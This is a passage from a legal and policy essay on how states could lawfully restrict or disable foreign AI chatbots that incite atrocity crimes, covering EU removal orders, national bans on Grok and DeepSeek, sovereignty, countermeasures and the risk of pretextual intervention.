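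4. The authority in the company's home state has 72 hours to check the order, according to Religion and Security. If it finds a serious breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order lapses and the company restores the content.

The company and the person who posted the content can ask for this review. They can also go to court, but only in the state that issued the order, as VUB's *Regulating online terrorist content* explains. Companies that systematically disobey face penalties of up to 4 per cent of their turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *Terrorist content online*.

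Companies almost always comply with EU orders to remove terrorist content. Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, 203 of them to providers outside Germany, and that companies failed to carry out only 0.8 per cent, or about two. Use varies greatly between countries. All the member states together issued 349 orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders* (2024), while Ireland's police issued their first in 2025, as the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* records.

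Companies may comply with orders that are unjustified. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), warns that companies may remove lawful content. It also finds that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. According to the report, a company must remove the content before it can dispute whether it is terrorist.

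The EU could easily extend this system to incitement to atrocity crimes. The definition of terrorist content already includes incitement to terrorist acts, and EU law treats killing people to seriously intimidate a population as terrorism, so a public call to massacre a minority may already qualify. Member states must also criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against racial, religious and ethnic groups, which gives them the beginnings of a common definition.

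The obstacles are much greater outside the EU. Inside it, companies obey an order from a foreign police force within an hour because member states share legislation, a court and a charter of rights, and can impose heavy fines. The United States has no such arrangement with Ethiopia or Myanmar, and American courts would not allow one to override the constitution. The orders also apply only to users in the EU, so if France issued one against posts about Tigray, people in Tigray could still read the posts.

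Chatbots are a further problem because the regulation covers publicly visible content that a company stores for its users. To stop incitement in private conversations, an authority would have to order the company to correct or suspend the service. Doing so may take longer than an hour and affects every user. Suspending a chatbot that people rely on during a war could do much more harm than removing a lawful post for three days.

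The home state's review is the part most worth copying. Under a treaty on incitement, an affected state could issue an order limited to its own territory, the provider could comply at once, and the home state could cancel the order within days if it was abusive. The affected state could then act quickly, while the home state kept the final decision. This would not help people whose own government was inciting the violence, because that government would not issue the order.

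### Measures against AI services

Italy was the first Western country to restrict a major chatbot. In March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI geo-blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored access about a month later.

When the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January 2025 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* describes the order as definitive and immediate, so it had no end date. According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection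 authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians were still using the website, and the Garante considered this enough to bring DeepSeek under EU law.

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and the Italian order did not affect copies that people had downloaded. It did not need to, because a model running on someone's own computer sends no data to China. If the order had been meant to stop incitement, those copies would have been as dangerous as the website.

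In July 2025 Türkiye became the first country to censor Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that also replies to posts on X. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that an Ankara court blocked about 50 of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. A minister said that Türkiye had not imposed a total ban, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that Grok posted the insults after a temporary change to its filters, and that the authorities never carried out a separate order to ban the chatbot.

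That September, another Turkish order targeted Grok's whole account on X on grounds of national security and public order. X had not enforced it by 12 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye blocks access to Grok's X account over national security concerns*. An Istanbul court cited the same grounds when it blocked posts by Grok along with 177 news reports and social media posts about allegations involving a deputy minister, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. A government would also cite public order to block real incitement, so the stated ground alone is little help in judging whether a block is justified.

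Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January 2026, becoming the first countries to block Grok altogether, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). People had been using it to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia's communications minister said the block would protect the public from "fake pornographic content", as quoted in *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok* (Nusca, 2026). The Philippines soon blocked Grok too.

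Internet providers blocked Grok by no longer translating its web address into the number a computer needs to reach it, so users could immediately get around the blocks by switching to another service that translates addresses or using a VPN, as eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* describes. But the blocks put pressure on the company. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access within about two weeks, after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia's ministry announced on 1 February that it was lifting its block conditionally, after X had promised "concrete steps" in writing, and threatened another suspension if violations continued, RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports. xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market,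 according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*.

It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the blocks, because regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also pressing xAI over the same images. But the episode shows that a provider can change a chatbot for one country within weeks. A company that has done this to exclude pornography cannot easily claim that it is unable to do the same for calls for murder.

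No state appears to have restricted an AI service because of a risk of atrocity crimes. States have instead cited privacy, insults, national security and sexual images. Governments could have cited hatred in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic abuse in the same week that it insulted Erdoğan. Poland's digital minister said that he would report Grok to the European Commission, and xAI deleted posts and apologised, but no country cut off the chatbot over them. That was probably proportionate in a stable country, but the same posts about a minority that militias were already attacking would have called for a faster response.

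### Resistance from host states

American law has long protected companies from foreign rulings on speech. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. The act covers only defamation, but the Constitution and the Communications Decency Act give companies similar arguments against other orders, and Google has used such arguments successfully in California.

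Since 2025 the US government has also punished people who issue such orders. That May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreign officials responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. He also objected to officials' demands that American platforms adopt global moderation policies. In July the government revoked Moraes's visa and then froze any assets he had in the United States, accusing him of suppressing free speech and ordering arbitrary detentions. It lifted the financial sanctions in December.

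That same month, after the European Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act, the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the Act, and on four campaigners. Two of the campaigners run HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online hatred. Because the bans affected people who had no power to order anything, a charity that warns a provider about incitement might now worry about its staff's visas.

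A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would go further by letting people and companies sue foreign governments that try to censor speech in the state.

Rubio's policy leaves some room for orders against incitement because it concerns expression that American law protects, and that law does not protect a call intended and likely to produce imminent killing. An order that applies only in the affected state also leaves Americans' speech alone. But such limits may not protect officials from American penalties. The United States penalized Moraes even though his suspension of X applied only in Brazil. However, some of his other orders concerned people living in the United States, and Washington also had a political quarrel with him over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro.

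Other host states retaliate too. Russia blocked 81 European media outlets in June 2024 after the EU added more Russian outlets to its ban. By May 2026, China had used its regulation on countering improper foreign jurisdiction to block an EU attempt to obtain data. A state that wants logs from a Chinese AI provider could face the same refusal.

### Accepted, contested and rejected

States broadly accept that a government may block a foreign service on its own territory, but they disagree about the reasons for blocking and its extent. Companies accept territorial limits more readily than global ones. X, for example, agreed to geo-block the Sydney video. An affected state therefore has a fairly strong case for asking a provider to suspend or correct a chatbot for users in that state, provided that the measure is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

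Orders that apply worldwide remain contested. Canada's highest court has upheld one, EU law permits them within undefined limits, and an Australian judge would not allow one without clear words from Parliament. Jurisdiction over harm in a third country is even less certain, and the Kenyan judges may be the first to rule fully on it in a case about mass violence.

American courts have refused to enforce foreign orders that conflict with American law on speech, and they are unlikely to make an exception even when the issuing state fears a massacre. An acting state can still use access to its own market to make a provider comply, as Brazil did. But none of these cases supports a third state ordering a provider to cut off users in the affected state without that state's agreement. The third state would need a treaty, a Security Council decision or some other exception to the rules on sovereignty.

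## What does sovereignty forbid, and what are the exceptions?

Three rules limit what a state may do to stop a foreign AI service's incitement without the host state's agreement or a Security Council decision. The state may not enforce its law on another state's territory, coerce another state in matters that state is free to decide, or use force against it. The milder measures break none of these rules and need no special justification. An air strike can break all three. States disagree most about remote operations that disable a server without damaging anything.

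### Enforcing the law on foreign territory

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but in 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The court held that a state may apply its law to events abroad unless some rule forbids it, but may not, without permission, exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State".

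Lawyers have since narrowed the first part of the ruling, and most now expect a real connection between a state and what it regulates. The second part is still the basic rule on enforcement. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) gives official investigations on foreign soil as an example of what a state may not do without consent, Security Council authorisation or a similar exception.

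A state exercises no power when it warns a provider or asks the provider's government for help. A state that blocks a chatbot at home, or freezes money in its own banks, acts on its own territory. An order with effect abroad is harder to classify. A court can fine a provider's local subsidiary for refusing to suspend a chatbot in the affected state, because it collects the fine at home. But a bank account in the acting state is a weak connection to conversations between a company in a second country and users in a third. Officials who went to the host state to seize a server or copy its logs would clearly break the rule, even if the company let them in, because a company cannot waive its government's rights.

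### Coercing the host state

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbours. The ICJ ruled in 1986 that this was both unlawful intervention and an unlawful use of force. Braverman (2022), then the British attorney general, quotes the Court's definition in *International Law in Future Frontiers*. Intervention is unlawful if it concerns matters that a state may decide freely, such as its political system, and "uses methods of coercion" to influence those decisions.

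Economic pressure seldom meets this definition. The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and banned trade with it, and the Court did not regard any of that as a breach of the rule. Sanctions against an AI company, or even its host state, are therefore usually lawful unless they break a trade or investment treaty, and a diplomatic request carries even less legal risk.

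A host state's law on free speech is part of its political system, so outsiders may not coerce the state into changing it. But a party to the Genocide Convention has agreed not to ignore a serious risk of genocide, so pressing it to meet that obligation does not interfere with a free choice. The host state has much more discretion over hateful speech that doesn't indicate a risk of genocide.

Governments define coercion differently. Braverman says it includes depriving a state of control over its own affairs, even if nobody is trying to make it do something specific. Her examples are attacks on hospitals, energy supplies, the economy and elections. New Zealand looks for an intention to take control away from the state. The African Union defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, whether or not it succeeds. CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, reproduces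 that position in *Common position of the African Union (2024)*.

Secretly disabling a private company's chatbot might not be coercion under any of these definitions, since the host government may not notice. That could change if the same data centre also handled a hospital's records.

### Using force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits force against another state. The accepted exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack. Incitement by a chatbot is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data centre to stop the incitement could not claim self-defence. A cyber operation also counts as force if its effects are comparable to those of a physical attack, such as deaths or serious damage. Suspending a chatbot would not count as force, because its effects would be far less severe.

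The United Kingdom claims another exception. Wright (2018), then attorney general, said in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* that a state may in exceptional circumstances use force to avert "an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". Few governments agree. The ICJ wrote in the Nicaragua case that force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights, and in 2000 the Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. Even under the British view, a government would struggle to justify an air strike on a data centre by citing what might happen if a chatbot kept running.

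### Remote operations that use no force

If an operation neither uses force nor coerces the host state, its legality depends on whether interfering with a computer in another country is itself a breach of that country's sovereignty. The British government thinks it is not. Wright accepted that sovereignty is fundamental but could not derive a ban on cyber activity from it beyond the rule against intervention, and Braverman repeated this position in 2022. Britain could therefore consider it lawful to disable a foreign chatbot if the effects on the host state were modest.

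France's defence ministry took nearly the opposite position in 2019, treating a state's penetration of French computer systems as a breach of sovereignty. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "pure" sovereignty and contrasts it with "relative" sovereignty, under which a minor intrusion is a breach only if it causes some harm. Only France, Iran and Switzerland had endorsed the pure version before the African Union, which has 55 members, did so in 2024. The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another country unlawful, however slight the effects.

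New Zealand's 2025 statement is between the two. It treats significant harmful effects in another country as a breach of sovereignty, but does not treat every intrusion as one. It also accepts "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors. This exception probably refers to hackers, though a government could try to apply it to a network of automated accounts. Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025), Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full and that an operation can be unlawful without amounting to force, and South Korea's position is close to Thailand's.

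*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued in July, claims that every country has a "digital sovereignty" that extends beyond computers to its choice of AI technologies and services. It also objects to countries unilaterally imposing rules on others. A host state that took this view might protest even an order to a provider or a ban on chip exports.

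UN talks have not settled the dispute. Negotiators between 2021 and 2025 reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace but disagreed on whether new binding rules were needed (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026, *International law*). Switzerland, speaking for 33 states at the UN body that has taken over the talks, said that clarifying how the law applies in practice would be central to the body's work, according to a UN transcript.

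Lawfare reports that most states that have taken a public position reject the British view that sovereignty is not a separate rule of international law. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017) argued that such a rule had no support in what states did or in what they believed the law to be. That argument was more persuasive before the African Union and many governments had stated their views. It still has some force, because governments that object to intrusions also break into foreign computers to spy. But a state planning to disable a server abroad should expect most governments to call the operation unlawful.

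### The 2016 operation against Islamic State media

American officials faced the question in 2016, when the military planned to disrupt the online propaganda of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. The group's material was on hosting services in about 35 countries, many of them American allies, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*. Officials debated at the White House whether to tell those governments first. Military leaders argued that the law did not require notice and that a warning might leak.

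In November 2016, the US military authorised Operation Glowing Symphony, in which its operators deleted Islamic State propaganda and locked the group's media staff out of accounts. At least one agency formally objected to the operation's scope or necessity, according to the National Security Archive's *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (2020). The United States eventually notified several governments.

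*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) cites research showing that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly that month and had not recovered by April 2017. The operation may not have caused the decline, since Islamic State was also losing territory and Twitter was closing its supporters' accounts. American officials disagreed about the operation's lasting effect.

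The operation is a weak precedent for disabling an AI service because the United States was already fighting Islamic State, while a chatbot provider is not a party to any war. Telling a government is also different from getting its consent. None of the host governments seems to have protested publicly, but they may have agreed in private or been pleased to see Islamic State lose its accounts. They might have reacted differently if the target had been one of their own companies.

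Governments later acted against the same propaganda with the host states' cooperation. SecurityWeek reports that in 2018, after a two-year investigation coordinated by the EU police agency Europol, police seized servers used by Islamic State media in an operation across eight countries. Cooperation avoided the sovereignty problem, but two years is far too long when people fear an imminent massacre. The seizures did not end the propaganda either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Police Take Down ISIS-linked Servers Across Europe, US* describes another joint operation against servers that supported the group's media.

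### Consent and Security Council authorisation

Consent is the easiest exception to establish. The International Law Commission codified it in Article 20 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty, though courts treat much of them as customary law. A host state's consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful, but only within the limits of what the state agreed to. For example, a minister's permission for foreign technicians to suspend one account does not let them copy the company's logs. The acting state must therefore check who gave the consent and what it covers.

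In the earlier example of a company from state A with servers in state B, foreign agents would need B's consent to disable the servers. If A's government ordered the company to switch them off, no foreign agents would need to act on B's territory. Even B's consent may not be enough. If B's constitution would not let its own police suspend the chatbot, its courts may not let a foreign agency do so either.

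The Security Council can authorise action without the consent of the state where it takes place, unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution. The resolution would have to cover the specific measure. For example, an order to suspend a service would not authorise an air strike on the building where it runs.

### Countermeasures against a host state

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act by which a state responds to another state's breach, to make it comply. The ILC's articles and its commentary, reproduced in ILSA's *Countermeasures*, set strict conditions. Before disabling a server under this exception, the acting state would have to satisfy all of them:

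1. The host state has itself broken an international obligation. If the acting state is wrong about this, it becomes liable for its own breach, even if it acted in good faith.
2. The measure is directed at that state. If the service moves to servers in an innocent country, the exception does not justify disabling those.
3. The aim is to make the host comply, not to punish it. The measure must end when the host complies, and its effects should be reversible as far as possible, so the acting state should suspend a service in preference to wiping its data.
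4. The acting state has first demanded compliance and offered to negotiate. An urgent case allows some shortcuts, and Wright denies that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion.
5. The response is proportionate, involves no force and respects fundamental human rights.

The first condition is the main obstacle, because a private company's conduct is not normally its government's act. If a company's chatbot urges users in state C to attack a minority, state A is not responsible merely because the company is based there. A is responsible if its officials direct the campaign or if it adopts the campaign as its own. Otherwise, C needs to show that A itself has done something wrong.

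That wrong can be a failure to act, since the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cover omissions as well as actions. In the classic case, Corfu Channel, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other states".

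Lawyers now call this obligation due diligence. The African Union considers it binding in cyberspace and says that it applies once a state knows, or should have known, of the wrongful activity. The state must then do what its means allow, but does not have to succeed. New Zealand is not yet convinced that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, but holds that if it does, it would apply only when a state actually knows of the activity.

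A detailed warning would prove what the host knew and could also serve as the demand required before countermeasures. Without a warning, the acting state would have to infer that the host knew. The Court inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch on the channel, although it also held that control over territory is not enough to prove knowledge. A government that monitors its internet closely would likewise find it harder to plead ignorance.

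The duty of due diligence also applies only if the activity violates the affected state's rights, and international lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether private incitement does. A 1970 UN declaration forbids states to tolerate armed or subversive activity aimed at violently overthrowing another government. A chatbot that urges people to attack a minority but not the government fits that description poorly.

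Treaties may provide a better basis. CCDCOE's *Scenario 19* describes a government that spreads hatred against a minority through a platform based abroad. It suggests that the platform's host state may have breached the convention on racial discrimination, which requires states to prohibit racial incitement. The duty to prevent genocide might also apply, but the convention on civil and political rights probably would not, because the victims are outside the host state's control. The United States attached a free-speech reservation to the racial discrimination convention, so the argument based on that convention is weakest against one of the most important AI hosts.

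### Countermeasures by states that are not injured

Even if the host state has broken its obligations, the ILC's rules on countermeasures cover only measures taken by an injured state, which here would usually be the affected state. The affected state may lack the skills to disable a server, or its government may be behind the incitement. The ILC left open whether a third state may act instead.

Article 48 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lets any state demand an end to a breach of an obligation owed to all states, or to a group that includes it. The duty to prevent genocide is such an obligation, which is why The Gambia could sue Myanmar. Article 54 preserves the right of those states "to take lawful measures", but deliberately leaves open whether these include countermeasures, which would be unlawful without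 a legal excuse. *Third-Party Countermeasures* recounts that the International Law Commission provisionally accepted countermeasures by states not directly injured in 2000, but retreated after a handful of influential states strongly opposed them.

Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* distinguishes two kinds of countermeasure that governments often confuse. A state takes a third-party countermeasure because the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it as well, and a collective countermeasure because the injured state asked for help. The distinction matters for AI incitement because an affected state can ask a state with better technicians for help, but if its own government is running the campaign, only a third-party countermeasure is possible.

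In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that even if Nicaragua had wronged its neighbours, only they could have taken countermeasures, not the United States. Delerue notes that the case involved force and that the neighbours had not asked for help, so the court might be more likely to accept a peaceful countermeasure taken at the injured state's request.

By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on cyber operations. Delerue found that 11 of them had addressed whether states that were not injured may take countermeasures, and that six clearly supported some form of this. France and Canada rejected collective countermeasures. New Zealand was "open to the proposition" in 2020, and its June 2025 statement accepted that victims may request such help in limited circumstances. The African Union has reserved its position on countermeasures of any kind.

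Support for third-party countermeasures is growing, but seven states are too few to establish a customary rule. No state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure of any kind. There is more state practice with asset freezes and trade restrictions. Delerue lists measures against Myanmar's junta, Gaddafi's Libya, Assad's Syria and Russia that scholars have interpreted as third-party countermeasures. A third state would therefore have a stronger case for freezing a government's assets than for disabling a server.

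A countermeasure must still be directed at the wrongdoer. If C's government incites violence through a chatbot on servers in B, third states may have grounds to freeze C's assets, but they could justify an intrusion into B as a countermeasure only if B were itself in breach.

### Necessity

Necessity is the only exception that could excuse action against a host state that has neither consented nor done anything wrong. Under Article 25, the action must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host state, and the acting state must not have contributed to the danger. The ILC accepts in its commentary that the interest can belong to the international community as a whole, which would help a third state with no victims of its own plead necessity.

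The ICJ applies these conditions strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's plea that necessity had allowed Hungary to abandon a dam project agreed with Czechoslovakia, because the environmental dangers were uncertain and Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. A state that disabled a chatbot over incitement would likewise have to show that an attack was imminent and that disabling the service was the only means of averting it. It could not do this if the provider would have suspended the chatbot on request, or if the attackers would turn to the radio instead.

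The plea of necessity is most credible when a service is giving an armed group its victims' hiding places, and the provider and the host government cannot be reached in time. A brief suspension of the service might then qualify, but a months-long operation against a chatbot that insults a minority would not. Necessity does not excuse force that the UN Charter prohibits, and a state that relies on it may still owe compensation, for instance to other customers of the same data centre. The African Union has also reserved its position on necessity.

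### The case for a strict rule

The African Union's position is the most serious challenge to any broad exception, because it comes from states that may one day need protection. The Union warns that permission to enforce law abroad, or to cause minor harm there, would in practice benefit the states with the best technical capabilities. Even if the rule formally applied equally to both countries, an American agency could disable a server in Nairobi, but Kenya could hardly do the same in Virginia.

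Corfu Channel supports both this objection and the duty of due diligence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, saying it needed the evidence. The ICJ held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties. The judges feared that a right to intervene would be "reserved for the most powerful States", a phrase the African Union now quotes.

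Colonial history gives the objection more weight. King Leopold II of Belgium won European support for his rule over the Congo partly by promising to suppress the slave trade, then governed through forced labour and terror. James Crawford, who led the ILC's final work on state responsibility, associated countermeasures with "power politics and gunboat diplomacy", as Delerue quotes him. If outsiders once conquered a country in the name of protection, its government has good reason to distrust a foreign agency that offers to protect its minorities by entering its computers.

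A host state's free speech law also deserves respect. Its citizens may have decided, after their own experience of censorship, that the state should punish only direct calls to imminent violence. A foreign agency that disables a lawful service overrides that decision without persuading a legislature or a court, and the users it silences there cannot vote out the government behind it.

### What sovereign states owe in return

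Sovereignty does not free a state to ignore harm to others. In a 1928 dispute between the Netherlands and the United States over the island of Palmas, the arbitrator said that a state's exclusive control of its territory brings a duty to protect other states' rights there. The African Union cites this award in support of due diligence. In the 1990s, the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng and his colleagues developed a broader idea of "sovereignty as responsibility", which later became part of R2P. African governments also gave the African Union the right to intervene against atrocity crimes. In 2024 they objected to powerful states acting on their own judgement, not to all outside action.

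The free speech argument is also weaker than it first appears. *Scenario 19* notes that UN committees consider bans on racial incitement compatible with freedom of expression. The host state can often avoid the conflict by having the provider geo-block the service in the affected state, which leaves access unchanged for the host's own citizens. The host's constitution may still prevent it from ordering the block, but it has little reason to stop a company from agreeing to one voluntarily.

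This reply shows that a host state must take a credible warning seriously, but not that whoever sent the warning may act if the host does nothing. Albania's failure did not entitle Britain to sweep the mines, and the case for a unilateral operation against a foreign server is weaker when the host's breach is disputed. The objection is much weaker against measures a state takes within its own territory, because they leave the host free to make its own decisions.

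### The legal status of each measure

| Measure | Status without the host state's consent | What the acting state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the provider | Lawful | No exception |
| Request to the host state | Lawful | No exception |
| Blocking at home | Lawful under these three rules | A domestic law that respects human rights, and compliance with any trade treaty |
| Order with effect abroad | Contested if the acting state has little connection to the users; enforcement by its officials abroad is unlawful | The affected state's agreement strengthens the case for the order; enforcement abroad needs the consent of the state where it happens |
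| Sanctions | Usually lawful if they only refuse trade, finance or entry; unlawful if they break a treaty or another state's immunity | For an otherwise unlawful sanction, a Council decision or a valid countermeasure; third-party countermeasures remain disputed |
| Disabling cyber operation | Unlawful for France and the African Union; depends on the effects for New Zealand; lawful for the United Kingdom unless it amounts to intervention or force | Host consent, Council authorisation or a countermeasure against a host in breach; necessity in rare emergencies |
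| Physical force | Unlawful | Host consent, Council authorisation or self-defence against an armed attack; the British humanitarian exception has little support |

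## How could a power to intervene be abused?

Before a state acts against a foreign AI service, it has to judge that people are in danger and that the service is contributing to the danger. It can get either judgement wrong, or invent the danger to justify something it already wanted to do.

### Genocide as a pretext

On 24 February 2022 Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation" in Ukraine. He said its purpose was to protect people who had suffered "abuse and genocide" by the Ukrainian government for eight years. He was referring to the Donbas, an eastern region where Ukrainian forces had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. Two days later Ukraine asked the ICJ to declare that no genocide had taken place there and to order Russia to halt the operation.

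The Court answered the urgent part of that request in 18 days. On 16 March it ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately, as the Peace Palace Library's *Allegations of Genocide Case (Ukraine v. Russian Federation)* records, but Russia kept fighting. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Provisional Measures Order* notes that the judges had seen no evidence to support Russia's allegation. They also doubted that the Genocide Convention would have authorised the use of force anyway.

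In *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention* (2024), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's larger claim, that the invasion itself violated the Convention. It reasoned that a state does not breach its duty to prevent genocide merely by accusing another state of genocide in bad faith, and that the rules on the use of force come from outside the Convention. But it confirmed, as it had indicated in 2007, that no state may rely on this duty "to act beyond the limits permitted elsewhere by international law".

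This gives a host state only partial protection. If a neighbour falsely accused a chatbot of inciting genocide and broke into the chatbot's servers, the Convention would not excuse the intrusion. But the host could not sue under the Convention over the false accusation, and would need another treaty that gave a court jurisdiction.

Ukraine can still seek a declaration that there is no credible evidence that it committed genocide in the Donbas. The judges allowed this claim because a war was under way and Russia had allegedly acted on its accusation. A host state that had only been accused might not get a hearing.

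In December 2025 the Court admitted counter-claims in which Russia accuses Ukraine of genocide. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic sees this as a misuse of legal procedure to punish a victim. *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia’s Counter-claims Admissibility Order* (Foysal, 2026) argues that Russia has made its own task harder, because it must now prove genocide by "fully conclusive" evidence and will very probably fail. Foysal is probably right about the outcome. But the written arguments run until December 2027, and Russia can present its allegation as a serious case before the world's highest court until the judges rule.

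A defender of intervention could reply that Russia did not need a new legal power. It invoked self-defence as well as genocide, and it ignored the Court's order. A limited power to have a chatbot corrected or geo-blocked would not have helped Russia occupy territory. This reply is convincing for the milder measures but much less so for disabling servers abroad, since intelligence agencies have many other reasons to want access to those servers.

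AI also makes it easier to fabricate a pretext for intervention. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user asks, so an official could get a model to call for violence, then publish its answer without the prompts that produced it. The provider's logs might be the only way to prove what he had done.

### Silencing the people at risk

Governments that cut communications during violence usually say they are keeping order. In June 2019 Myanmar's government stopped mobile internet in nine townships of Rakhine and Chin states, where the army was fighting the Arakan Army, an insurgent group. The government cited disturbances of the peace and the use of the internet to coordinate illegal activities. The restrictions lasted, with some interruptions, until February 2021. For more than a year of that time, Myanmar was under the ICJ's order to protect the Rohingya. Many of the Rohingya who remained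 in the country lived in these townships, and the shutdown left them no easy way to report what the army was doing.

In June 2020 the killing of Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer, set off ethnic attacks in Ethiopia. The government switched off the internet nationwide for about three weeks, saying it was doing so to stop calls for violence. More than 160 people still died in the unrest. A much longer blackout in Tigray began with the war that November, and the government blamed it partly on sabotage by its opponents.

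Internet shutdowns are becoming more common. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the annual count by the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, documented at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). The total includes blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases, and Myanmar had the most shutdowns, with 95.

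Seventy of the shutdowns coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses in the same area. The overlap does not prove that the authorities meant to hide the abuses, and Access Now campaigns against every shutdown. In January 2025, Myanmar's army cut phone and internet services in Tamu, a township near the Indian border, while bombing nearby towns. An aid worker there said residents ran for their shelters whenever the signal dropped, because they had come to expect an air strike.

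Suspending one chatbot should not be treated like shutting down a region's communications, because people can still telephone, send messages and publish photographs. But a government responsible for the violence could use a foreign campaign against one chatbot as an excuse to block everything else. Outsiders should therefore ask the provider to suspend the chatbot, and be wary of asking such a government to block it.

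### Which states could become targets?

States already cut off people's communications across borders, mostly where they are the stronger side. Rosson and Anthonio count 18 such shutdowns in 2025. China cut mobile internet and phone lines in Myanmar's border villages, Thailand cut services in Myanmar and Cambodia, and Israel cut them in Gaza. In the clearest exception, Ukrainian hackers disrupted two large Russian internet providers.

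A power to act against AI services would probably follow the same pattern. The United States and China host the leading providers, can veto Security Council action and can retaliate economically. A small state that rents server space to foreign companies has none of these defences.

The more severe the measure, the fewer governments can use it against a powerful company. Any government or charity can send a warning to the largest American company, and a country with a big market can threaten to exclude it. Very few countries can sanction that company effectively, and almost none could safely attack its servers. The strongest measures would therefore fall mostly on small providers in weak states, while the services with the most users would escape them.

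The International Criminal Court has shown how damaging apparent selectivity can be. Until 2022, twenty years after it opened, all its public arrest warrants were for people from Africa, and several African governments accused it of bias. The accusation was only partly fair, since some African governments had themselves asked the Court to investigate. But leaders who had reason to fear prosecution could use it as an argument, and people took it seriously.

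Saving people in one country is not wrong merely because nobody saves people in another, but selective intervention is still evidence of motive. If a government acts against a rival's chatbot after ignoring similar output from an ally's, others have good reason to doubt that it is acting to prevent atrocities.

### What civilians lose

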